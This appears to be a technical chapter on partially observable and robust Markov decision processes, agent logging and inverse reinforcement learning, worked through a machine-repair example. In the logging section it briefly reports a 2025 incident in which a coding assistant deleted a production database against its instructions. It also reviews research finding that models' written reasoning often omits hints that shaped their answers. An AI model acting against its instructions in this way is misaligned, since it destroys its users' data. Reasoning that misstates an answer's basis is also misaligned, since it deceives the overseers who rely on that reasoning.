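Åström showed that the belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. We can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP in which nothing is hidden. The reward for an action is then its expected reward under the belief, and the optimality equation keeps its form. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so the methods for finite models no longer apply directly.

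Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and number x, whether some policy has a long-run average reward above x. They adapted an older result about probabilistic automata, which read a string of letters and move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. The older result is that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether some string makes it accept with a probability above a given threshold. A blind agent faces the same problem as someone choosing the string, because it picks a sequence of actions and never learns which states they lead to.

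According to the abstract of the longer journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, finding even an approximate answer is undecidable for undiscounted objectives. With discounting, an approximate answer can be computed. At γ = 0.9, the agent's actions after step 100 can change the value of running the machine by at most 0.01, so a program could in principle check every plan of 100 steps.

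As γ approaches 1, the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ converges to the best long-run average. But no formula can determine how close to 1 γ must be for the discounted solution to answer the average-reward problem, because such a formula would give an algorithm for the undecidable problem. For ordinary MDPs, by contrast, Allamigeon and colleagues computed a safe discount factor from the size of the model.

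### What a finite memory can still do

The rule that waits for three "worn" readings in a row needs only a small counter, yet it earns within about 0.01 of the best policy. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, proved more generally that for every POMDP and every ε > 0, some policy with finite memory has a long-run average within ε of the best.

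This gives a partial algorithm. A program can list all finite-memory policies, starting with the smallest memories, and compute the gain of each. It can do this because a policy with a finite memory produces an ordinary finite Markov chain. If some policy has a gain above x, the program eventually finds one; otherwise it searches forever. At any moment it has a policy with a known gain, but it can't in general determine how much better the policies it hasn't checked are.

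An agent may need to remember something from long ago. Suppose a light shows which of two levers works, but only at the start. A bell then rings at random times, and pulling the right lever when it rings earns a reward that the agent can't see. Pulling either lever at any other time breaks the machine for good. An agent with one bit of permanent memory never makes a mistake. An agent that remembers only the last 1,000 steps will sooner or later go more than 1,000 steps without a bell, and will then have to guess. Chatterjee and colleagues call this limited memory finite recall, and show that it isn't enough in general. It is enough for blind models, where a sequence of actions that eventually repeats, such as "repair after every 11 runs", can come within any ε of the best.

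Their paper leaves open whether an agent can always get within ε of the best average by acting only on its current belief. Even if it can, such a policy may need unlimited memory, because exact beliefs may take more and more memory to store as the run goes on.

*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) shows that, for certain average-reward goals that the agent must meet with probability 1, an algorithm can determine whether some finite-memory policy meets the goal, but no algorithm can do so when policies may use unlimited memory.

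### Hidden-state problems that can be solved

Undecidability means that no single method works for every POMDP, but many individual problems are still easy, such as the machine with a sensor. In that problem, each repair resets the belief to zero, and the agent only has to decide when to end each cycle.

*Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie et al., 2024) identifies a class of blind models that an algorithm can solve approximately. In these models, the effect of the starting state fades over time, whatever actions the agent takes. The machine without its sensor belongs to this class. After 21 runs, starting Good rather than Worn changes the probability of each current state by less than 0.01, and a single repair removes the difference entirely. The agent can therefore decide from a limited number of recent actions, which reduces the infinite set of beliefs to a finite one. The exact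 best average remains undecidable even in this class.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie consider "revealing" POMDPs, in which the agent sometimes learns the true state. Whenever the world moves to a state, there is some chance of a signal that only that state can produce. Their example is a sensor that reports either the exact value or nothing. The machine's sensor gives no such signal, since both readings can occur in both states. The machine model would be revealing if an inspector came by at random, say once in a hundred steps, and reported the true state.

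Their method first finds regions in which the agent can stay forever and estimates the best average reward within each. It then replaces staying with a one-step bet. Whenever a signal reveals the state, the agent may "commit", and it wins with a probability equal to the best average reward it could get from there, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Maximising the chance of winning gives the same value as maximising the long-run average. Asadi and colleagues prove that the method takes at most exponential time in the size of the model, and that every algorithm needs exponential time on some models. The inspector therefore makes the problem solvable in principle, though a large model may still take too long to solve.

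### How much data the repair decision needs

Now suppose the agent can see the state again but doesn't know the chance p that a run wears a Good machine. Under "always repair", a cycle has 1/p runs on average and one repair, so the gain is

(10/p − 8)/(1/p + 1) = (10 − 8p)/(1 + p).

This is above 6, the gain of never repairing, only if p is below 2/7 (about 0.286), which is also where the action gap reached 0. The true value of p, 0.2, is below that threshold, but not by much.

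The number of runs needed to tell 0.2 from 2/7 depends on what the agent wants to establish. After n runs of a Good machine, the observed fraction of wears has a standard error of about 0.4/√n. The 60 runs mentioned earlier are enough for an agent that compares this fraction with 2/7 to choose correctly about 95% of the time. A more careful agent might repair only if a fraction as low as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the true chance of wear is 2/7. It needs about 270 runs to pass this test 95% of the time when the true chance is 0.2. Only runs of a Good machine count, so an agent that always repairs needs about 320 steps to collect 270 of them. An agent that never repairs sees about five such runs and then learns nothing more about p.

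### Plugging in, averaging and planning for the worst

The plug-in agent, which stopped repairing after the ten-line log showed two wears in six runs, treats its estimate as exact. It would act the same way after 2,000 wears in 6,000 runs, although that evidence would be far stronger.

A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over p. This turns the unknown model into a POMDP whose hidden state is p, which never changes. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the belief depends only on how many runs caused wear and how many didn't.

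After the ten-line log, this agent assigns a 32% probability to p being below 2/7. If it had to commit to one policy now, it would choose never to repair, because it expects an average reward of only 5.27 from repairing forever. But it can keep repairing for a while, count the wears and stop if p looks too high. If it eventually learns p and then picks the better policy, its expected average is 6.34. Any reward it loses while experimenting doesn't affect the long-run average, but it matters to an owner who plans to scrap the machine soon.

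A robust agent considers a set of models and judges each policy by its gain in the worst of them. If it uses the interval of 4% to 78% that the optimistic agent took from the same log, the worst case for repairing is 78%. Repairing then earns only 2.1 per step, so the robust agent never repairs.

| Method | What it assumes after the ten-line log | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | p is 1/3 | never repairs |
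| Bayesian, committing now | repairing earns 5.27 on average | never repairs |
| Bayesian, still learning | learning p first allows 6.34 on average | repairs often enough to learn p |
| Robust | p is 0.78 | never repairs |
| Optimistic | p is 0.04 | repairs for now |

More data narrows the differences but may not remove them. Suppose p is known to be between 0.15 and 0.30. An agent that uses the midpoint, 0.225, calculates a gain of 6.69 from repairing, and a Bayesian agent that considers every value in the interval equally likely expects 6.71, so both repair. But at p = 0.30, repairing earns 5.85, which is below 6, so a robust agent still never repairs.

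The Bayesian answer depends on the prior, so two owners with different priors may reasonably disagree. The robust answer doesn't use a prior, but it depends entirely on the set's limits. If the upper limit were 0.28 instead of 0.30, the robust agent would repair.

### Sets of models

A robust agent uses the optimality equation with one addition:

g + h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + min over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′) h(s′)].

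An agent with an uncertain model can imagine an adversary who sees its action and then picks the worst allowed transition probabilities. If p can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.30, the adversary picks 0.30. Setting h(Good) = 0 then gives g = 6 and h(Worn) = −13.3. Running a Worn machine scores −7.3 and repairing it scores −8, so running is better.

The state-by-state equation works because the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. A set with this property is called SA-rectangular. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with S-rectangularity, a weaker condition in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but may face a joint limit on its choices across the actions within a state.

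A joint limit on the adversary can make randomising worthwhile. Suppose the agent has two repair kits that cost 2 per use, and the adversary can make either one fail at each attempt, but not both. An agent that always uses the first kit may never fix the machine, but one that chooses a kit by coin flip at each attempt succeeds half the time and averages (50 − 4)/7 = 6.57 per step, which is better than never repairing. Randomising would not help if the adversary could make both kits fail at once, as an SA-rectangular set would allow.

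*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) cites a proof that, under SA-rectangularity, an adversary who can change the probabilities at every step produces the same worst-case average reward as one who has to fix them in advance. For the machine, varying p over time therefore can't lower the average reward further than holding it at 0.30.

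The choice of distance between models also affects the robust gain. The total-variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. The interval from 0.15 to 0.30 contains every probability within a distance of 0.075 of 0.225. Sets defined by this distance can include transitions that the original model rules out. The machine that can be sold earned 7 per step if the owner kept it and 3 once sold. If the adversary may shift 0.001 of probability at each step, it can ensure that the machine is eventually sold, and the best robust gain falls from 7 to 3. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, prevent this because they never give positive probability to a transition that has probability zero in the original model.

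That example also shows why total-variation sets make the theory easier. The adversary can always push the process towards the worst state, so the robust gain no longer depends on the starting state. The drawback is that an almost impossible event determines the whole answer in the sale example. Lu and colleagues prove that, for total-variation sets, the robust equation has a solution with the same gain in every state whenever the radius is positive. For Kullback–Leibler sets, their proof requires the original model to be weakly communicating and the radius to be small enough. In these cases a stationary policy is optimal, and under SA-rectangularity it can also be deterministic.

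### Robust Blackwell optimality

A robust policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the best worst-case discounted value for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy exists, by the same argument as for ordinary MDPs, when the set of models is SA-rectangular and has finitely many corners, as total-variation sets do. The adversary only needs the corners, because it minimises a linear function at each step. That leaves finitely many pairs of a stationary deterministic policy and a corner model, so the earlier argument about crossing points applies to their values. Above the last crossing, each policy's worst corner and the ranking of the policies stay the same.

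For the machine with p between 0.15 and 0.30, "never repair" is Blackwell-optimal in this sense. This proof doesn't apply to a Kullback–Leibler set, because its curved boundary can give it infinitely many corners. When the set has finitely many corners, the problem is a game in which the agent and the adversary take turns, and Allamigeon and colleagues extended their bounds to games of this type.

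### How many samples robustness costs

Robust planning can also require more data. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) give upper and lower bounds on the data required that match up to logarithmic factors, for SA-rectangular total-variation sets of radius at most σ. They assume that every policy has a single recurrent group of states in every allowed model, and that the agent can sample from the original model.

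Their results depend on how much the adversary can lower the gain. In each step it can move at most σ of the probability from the best next state to the worst, and the biases of those states differ by at most the span. The best robust gain is therefore at most σH₀ below the best ordinary gain, where H₀ is the span of the bias in the ordinary problem. For the machine with p allowed to range from 0.1 to 0.3, σ is 0.1 and H₀ is 15, so the gain can fall by at most 1.5. It actually falls by 1, from 7 to 6.

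If the agent can tolerate an error of about σH₀ or more, it can ignore the adversary and solve the ordinary model. With rewards between 0 and 1, that takes about SAH₀/ε² samples, where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. For smaller errors, the required number is about

SA[min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²]/ε²,

where H_σ is the span in the robust problem. If both spans are 10 and σ is 0.1, the two terms in the brackets are equal, so robustness doubles the number of samples. If both spans are 100, it multiplies the number by 11. The two spans can also be very different, since Yang and colleagues show that neither limits the other.

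| Result | Uncertainty sets | Condition | Samples for a policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, actor-critic method | SA-rectangular, total variation or Wasserstein | Strong mixing under the policies and models considered | (SA)²/ε², times a model-dependent constant |
| Yang and colleagues | SA-rectangular, total variation | Unichain in every allowed model | SA[min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²]/ε² for small ε |
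| Lu and colleagues | SA- or S-rectangular, several distances | Weakly communicating original model for divergence-based sets | SA H_σ²/(p_min² ε²) |

All three leave out logarithmic factors. The Wasserstein distance in the table measures how much probability has to move between states and how far. The actor-critic method improves a policy directly while separately estimating how good it is. In the last row, p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the original model, so the bound is very pessimistic when rare events are possible. In the warning-light example, 1/p_min² is more than a trillion, although the light affects nothing. This factor is one drawback of the result by Lu and colleagues, which covers many more models than the other two.

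### Risk and side constraints

An agent can also care about spread when it knows the model exactly. The risk-sensitive average replaces the expected total over T steps with

(1/(θT)) ln E[exp(θ(r₀ + … + r_{T−1}))] as T grows.

A negative θ penalises spread, and the score approaches the ordinary average as θ approaches 0. At θ = −0.1, always repairing the machine scores 5.49 and never repairing scores 6, so this agent never repairs even though it knows that p is 0.2. Discounting shrinks later rewards, which makes the agent less sensitive to risk as time passes, so the best discounted policy may change from step to step. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, show that part of Blackwell's result still holds when every state can follow every other in one step. For any fixed step n, once the discount factor is close enough to 1, the rule that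 the discounted agent uses at step n is optimal for the risk-sensitive average if the agent follows it forever.

A constrained agent maximises one average while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the repair crew can spend at most one step in ten on the machine, but "always repair" uses one in six. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) let the agent draw a deterministic policy at the start and follow it forever, and note that it needs at most two policies to draw from. Here it would draw "always repair" with probability 0.6 and "never repair" otherwise, for an expected average of 6.6. This meets the limit on average over the draws, but every run in which the agent draws "always repair" exceeds it. Repairing a Worn machine with probability 0.2 at each step also averages 6.6 and keeps every long run within the limit. If small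 violations are acceptable, the required number of samples is roughly SA(B + H)/ε², under a further condition on the variance. If they are not, Wei and colleagues divide this by ζ², where ζ is the margin by which some policy is known to satisfy the constraint.

### Are robust policies too cautious?

The usual complaint about robust policies is that they give up too much to avoid unlikely losses. The machine with p between 0.15 and 0.30 illustrates this. By not repairing, the robust agent avoids a loss of at most 0.15 per step, but it gives up 1.65 if p is 0.15. Its choice is better only if p is above 2/7, in the top tenth of the interval.

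One reply is that the agent's owner chose the set, and its radius controls how cautious the policy is. An owner who finds the policy too cautious can make the set smaller or collect more data. 270 runs would usually be enough to rule out values above 2/7. This reply is fair when the data come from a simulator or from other machines, but weaker when the robust agent has to collect its own data, because an agent that never repairs stops seeing Good machines and its interval doesn't narrow.

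Rectangular sets can make an agent more cautious than necessary. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these sets rule out correlated changes across different states and actions. Suppose the machine wears with probability 0.30 in one season and 0.10 in the other, but the owner doesn't know which season is which. With long seasons of equal length, always repairing averages about 7.1 either way. An SA-rectangular set treats the two seasons separately and allows 0.30 in both, so the worst case is again 5.85 and the agent never repairs. The practical reason to use rectangular sets is that without them the state-by-state equation generally fails and a robust policy becomes much harder to compute.

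An agent can also keep the set but change the criterion. It can compare each policy with the best one for the true p and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Repairing falls short by at most 0.15, while never repairing can fall short by 1.65, so this agent repairs. It still prepares for a bad case, but it also counts the rewards it might miss.

The case for worst-case planning is stronger when a wrong model could be disastrous. If a p of 0.30 meant that the plant burned down, an owner might give up 1.65 per step to avoid it. For this machine, the worst outcome of repairing is only slightly worse than the safe alternative, so the robust policy seems hard to justify. An observer who sees only that nobody repairs the machine can't tell whether the agent is planning for the worst case, averse to risk or impatient.

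## What an agent's log records and leaves out

A log is the time-ordered record of what an agent observed, did and received. An observer needs one to learn why an agent left a Worn machine alone. The machine's ten-line log holds the minimum: a state, an action and a reward for each step.

A reader can start estimating the chance of wear and the agent's habits from those three columns, but can't tell from them why the agent ran the Worn machine at step 7 and repaired it at step 8.

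### Fields that separate one explanation from another

Each field below would settle a question that the ten lines leave open.

| Field | Question it answers | What the ten lines can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation as received | What did the agent see? | Whether its gauge read "Good" at step 7, when the machine was Worn |
| Belief or memory | What had it inferred or remembered? | Whether it was counting runs since the last repair |
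| Available actions | What else could it have done? | Whether a repair crew was free at step 7 |
| Action probabilities | How likely was it to choose this action? | Whether it had a 100%, 50% or 5% chance of running the machine at step 7 |
| Exploration flag | Did it pick at random in order to learn? | Whether step 7 was an experiment or the action it thought best |
| Value estimates | How good did each action look? | Whether it overrated running a Worn machine |
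| Objective and discount factor | What was it trying to maximise? | Whether its discount factor was below 0.921, which would make running the better action |
| Model parameters | What did it assume about the machine? | Whether it put the chance of wear above 2/7 |
| Policy version | Which rule was in force? | Whether someone replaced the policy between steps 7 and 8 |
| Random seed | Would a rerun make the same choice? | Whether a coin-flipping agent really produced these three choices |

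Some of these fields affect how we judge the agent as well as how we explain its behavior. If its gauge read "Good" at step 7, the agent chose sensibly and the gauge needs fixing. If no crew was free, the agent had no choice to make. If its discount factor was 0.9, running was the better action at step 7, and we need to explain the two repairs instead.

A single field, such as the exploration flag, can add a lot to a log. Suppose the agent explores on 10% of steps by choosing at random between its two actions, so it takes the action it likes less 5% of the time. If it prefers repairing, the chance that it repairs, runs and repairs in the three Worn steps is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 4.5%. If it prefers running, the chance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.24%. These choices are therefore 19 times as likely if the agent prefers repairing, but an observer can only work this out by already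 knowing that the agent explores and how often. An agent that flips a coin would make the same choices 12.5% of the time, and the agent that counts to three would always make them. If only step 7 were flagged as exploration, an observer could rule out both of these agents and conclude that the agent prefers repairing.

Value estimates can partly serve the same purpose. In *The Secret Life of Traces*, Ancona, Daoui and colleagues describe a prototype in which a learned component guides an agent around an office and returns a value for every valid move, including the ones it rejects. Logging all these values helps answer "why not?" questions and separate exploration from ordinary choices. If the machine's agent had valued repairing at −15 and running at −16 at step 7, its choice to run must have been exploratory. If it had valued them the other way round, it was following a wrong estimate.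 The values don't identify every exploratory step, though, because a random choice between two actions picks the higher-valued one half the time.

An analyst can recompute some fields later. Given the exact observation and memory, a saved copy of the policy will reproduce the action probabilities and any value estimates, and with the random seed it should repeat the choice. Rerunning the policy can't recover a gauge reading or the crew's schedule. When storage is limited, it makes sense to first save what the agent received and which version was running. Action probabilities take little space, however, and they help in estimating what a different policy would have earned.

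### Testing whether the logged state is enough

Sometimes we can tell from the log itself that a field is missing. Under the formal definition used in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a subset of the state variables is sufficient if, once we know those variables and the action, the other variables don't help predict the reward or the subset's next values. Some optimal policy then uses only the variables in that subset.

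In the earlier example of a warning light that affects nothing, the machine's condition is sufficient without the light, so a planner can safely drop the light from the log. Someone trying to explain the agent's behavior still needs the light in the log, because the agent may repair the machine every time it comes on, even without a good reason to.

The simplest test for a missing variable is to split the log by what happened earlier. For five of the runs of a Good machine, the log has both the line before and the line after. The machine wore in two of the three runs where it had also been Good on the line before, and in neither of the two where it had just come out of repair. An ageing machine would produce this pattern, but even if age made no difference, both wears would fall among the first group of three with probability 3/10, so these runs are too few to show whether age matters. If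 the true chance of wear were 0.1 straight after a repair and 0.3 later, an analyst would need about 60 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Counting like this stops working when the state has many variables or continuous ones. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test for those cases:

1. A forward model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
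2. A backward model learns to predict the previous state and action from the current ones.
3. The analyst multiplies the errors of the two models and averages the products over the log. If the Markov property holds, the average should be near zero, because whatever the present leaves unknown about the past is no help in predicting the future.
4. The analyst repeats this for many random transformations of the variables and for several gaps between past and future. The test rejects the Markov property if the largest average is too big to put down to chance.

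In theory, the average in step 3 is zero as long as at least one of the two models is right. This matters because machine-learning models usually have some bias. Shi and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, the rate of false alarms approaches the level the analyst chose. Their proof assumes that the agent chooses its actions based only on the current state, so it doesn't cover the log of the agent that counts to three unless the count is part of the state.

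After a rejection, they add the previous step to the state and test again. They tried this on eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state for each hour combined blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. With one, two and three hours of history, the p-values (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the Markov property held) were 0, 0 and 0.001. With four hours the p-value was 0.068, above their cut-off of 0.01, so they stopped there.

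The policy learned with four hours of history also had the best estimated value, −52.6 compared with −90.8 for one hour. This is good evidence that one hour is too little, but the case for exactly four is weaker. A cut-off of 0.1 would have rejected four hours too. Eight hours gave an estimated value of −54.9, which is hard to distinguish from −52.6 with six patients.

Shi and colleagues conclude that part of the state is hidden if the test keeps rejecting the Markov property however much history they add. They checked this on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. When the log contained only what the agent heard, the test at the 10% level rejected the Markov property more than half the time in almost all settings. When they added the tiger's true position, the false alarm rate stayed near the chosen level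 in almost all settings. So the test can detect a hidden state, but with 50 to 200 short runs it can also miss one.

A rejection means that earlier lines contain information that the current line lacks, but it doesn't identify the cause. The machine may age, a part that nobody monitors may be failing, or the gauge may make errors that persist from one step to the next. Someone may also have swapped the machine halfway through, in which case the earlier lines reveal which machine is running. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends testing to decide how many past steps to include and when to switch to methods for hidden states.

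### Why a pass proves little

*Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) explains what tests for patterns in prediction errors can show. If older history predicts the errors, that is evidence that the state is insufficient, but finding no such pattern doesn't prove the Markov property. For example, the history might affect how widely outcomes vary without changing their average.

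*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) shows that a low violation score can be misleading. To compute the score, one model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and a second stage measures what share of the remaining error two earlier steps can remove. Mysore added noise to logs from six simulated tasks, with each error partly carrying over to the next step. A stronger carry-over should have raised the score, but across 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, the score rose in 7 and fell in 8. Mysore attributes the falls to the first model being flexible enough to fit the noise itself, which left nothing for the second stage to detect.

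The score also depended on which agent produced the log. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Mysore hid the velocities from the log. A trained agent's log scored 0.42 and a random agent's scored 0.002, although both lacked the velocities. Elsewhere, random agents' logs scored near zero even though they contained the same persistent noise as the other logs. Mysore treats these scores as a sign that the method avoids false alarms, but they look more like missed detections.

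Tests of this kind can also examine the agent's memory. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies two quick checks to sequences of behavioural states that it infers in language models. One compares the observed two-step transition probabilities with those implied by the one-step probabilities. The other tests whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. The paper finds that the simpler model, which uses only the last state, does better in most runs of reasoning models.

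In a log of ordinary length, neither check would be likely to catch the agent that counts to three. Under its rule, a Worn machine stays Worn for another step with probability 0.360 if it was Good the step before and 0.357 if it was Worn. The two-step probabilities are within 0.001 of those implied by the one-step probabilities. Detecting differences this small would take a record of millions of steps. The agent's memory is easy to see if we look further back, however. After exactly two Worn steps, a third follows with probability 0.56, and after three, a fourth never follows. A log can therefore pass both checks even when the agent has a longer memory.

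Actions would have shown this agent's use of the count more directly, since the count affects its choices but not how the machine responds to them. An analyst should test the agent's choices and the machine's responses separately, because a log can contain enough to model the machine and still leave out what the agent used to decide.

### Logs in use

Much recent work on logs concerns language-model agents, programs that call a large language model and act through tools such as web browsers and databases. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records each call to a model or tool as an input, an output and some metadata. The metadata can include the model's version and its temperature, which controls how random its output is. The paper treats the process as a partially observable MDP because the model receives only part of the program's state.

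The training records contain only the input, output and reward of each model call and omit how the program assembled the input. This is reasonable for training, since the model can respond only to what it receives. The records are less useful to an investigator who wants to know why the model received the wrong document.

Often only the final result of a run receives a reward, and the current method gives that total to every call in the run. If we treated the machine's log this way, the reward column would show 60 on all ten lines, and we couldn't tell from it whether step 7 was better than step 8.

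*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies 1,259 logs of agents using computers and the web. In its model, the next action depends on the goal and everything in the log so far, so no single line is a sufficient state. The logs include written reasoning only where it was available. The 273 web logs have no original screenshots or complete page snapshots, so a reader can see what the agent clicked but can't fully check what was on the page.

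Their dataset contains 1,403 agent errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In 172 of these recoveries, the annotators found no point where the agent recognised its mistake. In one example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages and then picks the right product. The log shows that the agent stopped switching, but not whether it noticed the loop.

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a pilot comparison of what an investigator could recover from six vendors' trace formats. The pilot looked for seven things: the inputs, the rules that applied, the operator's identity, the authorisation, the model's reasoning, the action and the resulting state. Partial evidence received half credit. The action was fully recoverable in all six formats and the model's reasoning in none.

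| Trace format | Missing or partial, apart from reasoning | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Agents | Nothing | 85.7% |
| OpenAI Agents | Nothing | 85.7% |
| LangSmith and LangChain | Resulting state | 71.4% |
| Anthropic Claude tool use | Rules that applied | 71.4% |
| OpenTelemetry with Google Vertex | Rules, authorisation, resulting state | 42.9% |
| Model Context Protocol | Rules, operator's identity; inputs and resulting state are partial | 42.9% |

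The machine's log would score about 43% on this scale. Each line records the input and the action, and the next line records the resulting state.

Solozobov tested one hand-made example per format, with placeholder data and no logs from real deployments, so these scores are not a ranking of the vendors. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its only author also wrote the scoring scheme and the software. The software's settings also affect the scores, so a low score may come from the example or the conversion rather than the format. The result on reasoning follows partly from the definitions, because the scheme classes a model's reasoning as "opaque" in all these formats. Solozobov plans a larger study with 20 to 50 real traces per format and two annotators.

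The pilot also includes a real incident from July 2025, when a coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a production database despite instructions not to. From the public record, Solozobov could recover what the assistant did but not its authorisation or the rules it was working under. Replit's internal logs may contain more.

Wang, Sun and colleagues surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (November 2026) and found that logs commonly keep inputs, outputs, timings and context, but less often keep reasoning or permissions. Their explanation is that a logger can observe a tool call directly, but the agent or its designers have to expose the reasons for it. Even a very detailed log may therefore not show why the agent acted.

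What a log captures also depends on where the logger runs. Wang and colleagues find that most logging tools run inside the agent's software, where they have access to its context. A few run outside it, at the point where the agent contacts a tool or another system, and very few combine the two. In the machine example, the agent's log might record a repair at step 4 while the workshop's log shows that no crew came. An investigator would need both logs to find the discrepancy.

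Ancona and colleagues make a similar point about "why" questions in research on multi-agent systems, in which several software agents interact. A list of events is enough to check whether an agent broke a rule, they point out, but explaining an action also requires the state in which the agent took it. An agent may go to a restaurant because it is hungry or because the fridge is empty, and the event is "went to the restaurant" either way.

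The agents in this line of work often have explicit beliefs and plans, so a logger can write them down. Ancona and colleagues show a cleaning robot's log, which lists its beliefs, its plans, what it has just perceived and which event it chose to handle. An explanation program then combines such a log with the robot's plans. Their system is still a set of separate prototypes, and they converted the robot's log for the explanation program by hand. The approach is harder to apply to a language model, whose internal state is a vast number of values with no readable list of beliefs.

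### Written reasons as evidence

Language models produce text that looks like a readable account of their reasons. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logger that extracts the "thinking" part of a model's output and stores it with the agent's actions and its contacts with outside systems. The paper lists faithfulness to the agent's internal behaviour among the properties a log record should have, but reports no test of whether the extracted text is faithful. Such an entry shows that the model wrote the text. Other tools reconstruct likely reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from reasoning that the agent itself produced, and a log that contains both should label which is which.

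Experiments in 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning fully explains its answer. In a common design, researchers add a hint to a question, then check whether the hint changed the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. The 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between the thinking text and the final answer in open-weight models. Such differences are a reason to keep both in a log.

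Researchers disagree about how much these tests prove. One 2026 paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Another, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, finds that the results depend on which classifier judges the text. A percentage for how often a model is faithful therefore means little without the method. Written reasoning still seems worth logging, because it suggests explanations that an analyst can check. If the machine's agent wrote at step 7 that no repair crew was free, the analyst could check the crew's schedule, then rerun the same version of the agent with a crew available. If the agent still ran the Worn machine, the missing crew probably wasn't the reason.

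## Inferring an agent's goals from its actions

Even if a log records every state as the agent saw it and every action it took, and the observer knows how the machine works, the observer still has to infer the agent's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual calculation. It starts with behaviour and a model of the world, and looks for rewards that would make that behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes two uses for this: learning a skill from demonstrations, and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising. It also identifies the main difficulty, which is that a large set of rewards usually fits the same behaviour.

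### Why many rewards fit

Take an agent that never repairs. Write G for its reward from running a Good machine, W for running a Worn one and R for a repair. If it maximises the long-run average, its behaviour is optimal whenever

(5G + R)/6 ≤ W.

A longer log can't narrow down the three rewards any further. With G = 10 and W = 6, R can be −14 or any lower number. Three equal rewards also fit the log, because the agent then gains nothing from any choice and has no reason to repair. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the optimal policy, as in any MDP.

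Ng and Russell gave a general condition for discounted agents. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as follows. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, and P_π holds those under the agent's policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the discounted values of the states, so the condition requires the agent's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. Each inequality is linear in R, so a linear programme can search the rewards that satisfy the condition.

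This version assumes that rewards depend only on the state, which gives a misleading answer for the machine. Because the reward cannot include the cost of a repair, the only explanation for never repairing is that the agent likes a Worn machine at least as much as a Good one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Here that rule would pick the strongest preference for Worn machines that the analyst's limits allow, although nothing in the log supports a preference that strong.

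### Potential shaping

Potential shaping assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward a term that depends only on the difference in potential between successive states. If the potential is 5 when the machine is Worn and 0 when it is Good, the agent receives an extra 5 whenever the machine wears and loses 5 whenever it repairs the machine.

| State and action | Original reward | Expected reward after shaping |
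|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 10 | 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 |
| Worn, run | 6 | 6 |
| Worn, repair | −8 | −8 − 5 = −13 |

"Always repair" still averages (5 × 11 − 13)/6 = 7, and "never repair" still averages 6. Over any number of steps, the added terms sum to the final potential minus the initial one. This difference is never more than 5, so its effect on the average approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

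For a discounted agent, the added term must be γ times the potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Every policy's value from a state then falls by that state's potential, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The undiscounted figures of 11, 6 and −13 would make an agent with γ = 0.93 stop repairing, because they would raise its threshold from 0.921 to about 0.941.

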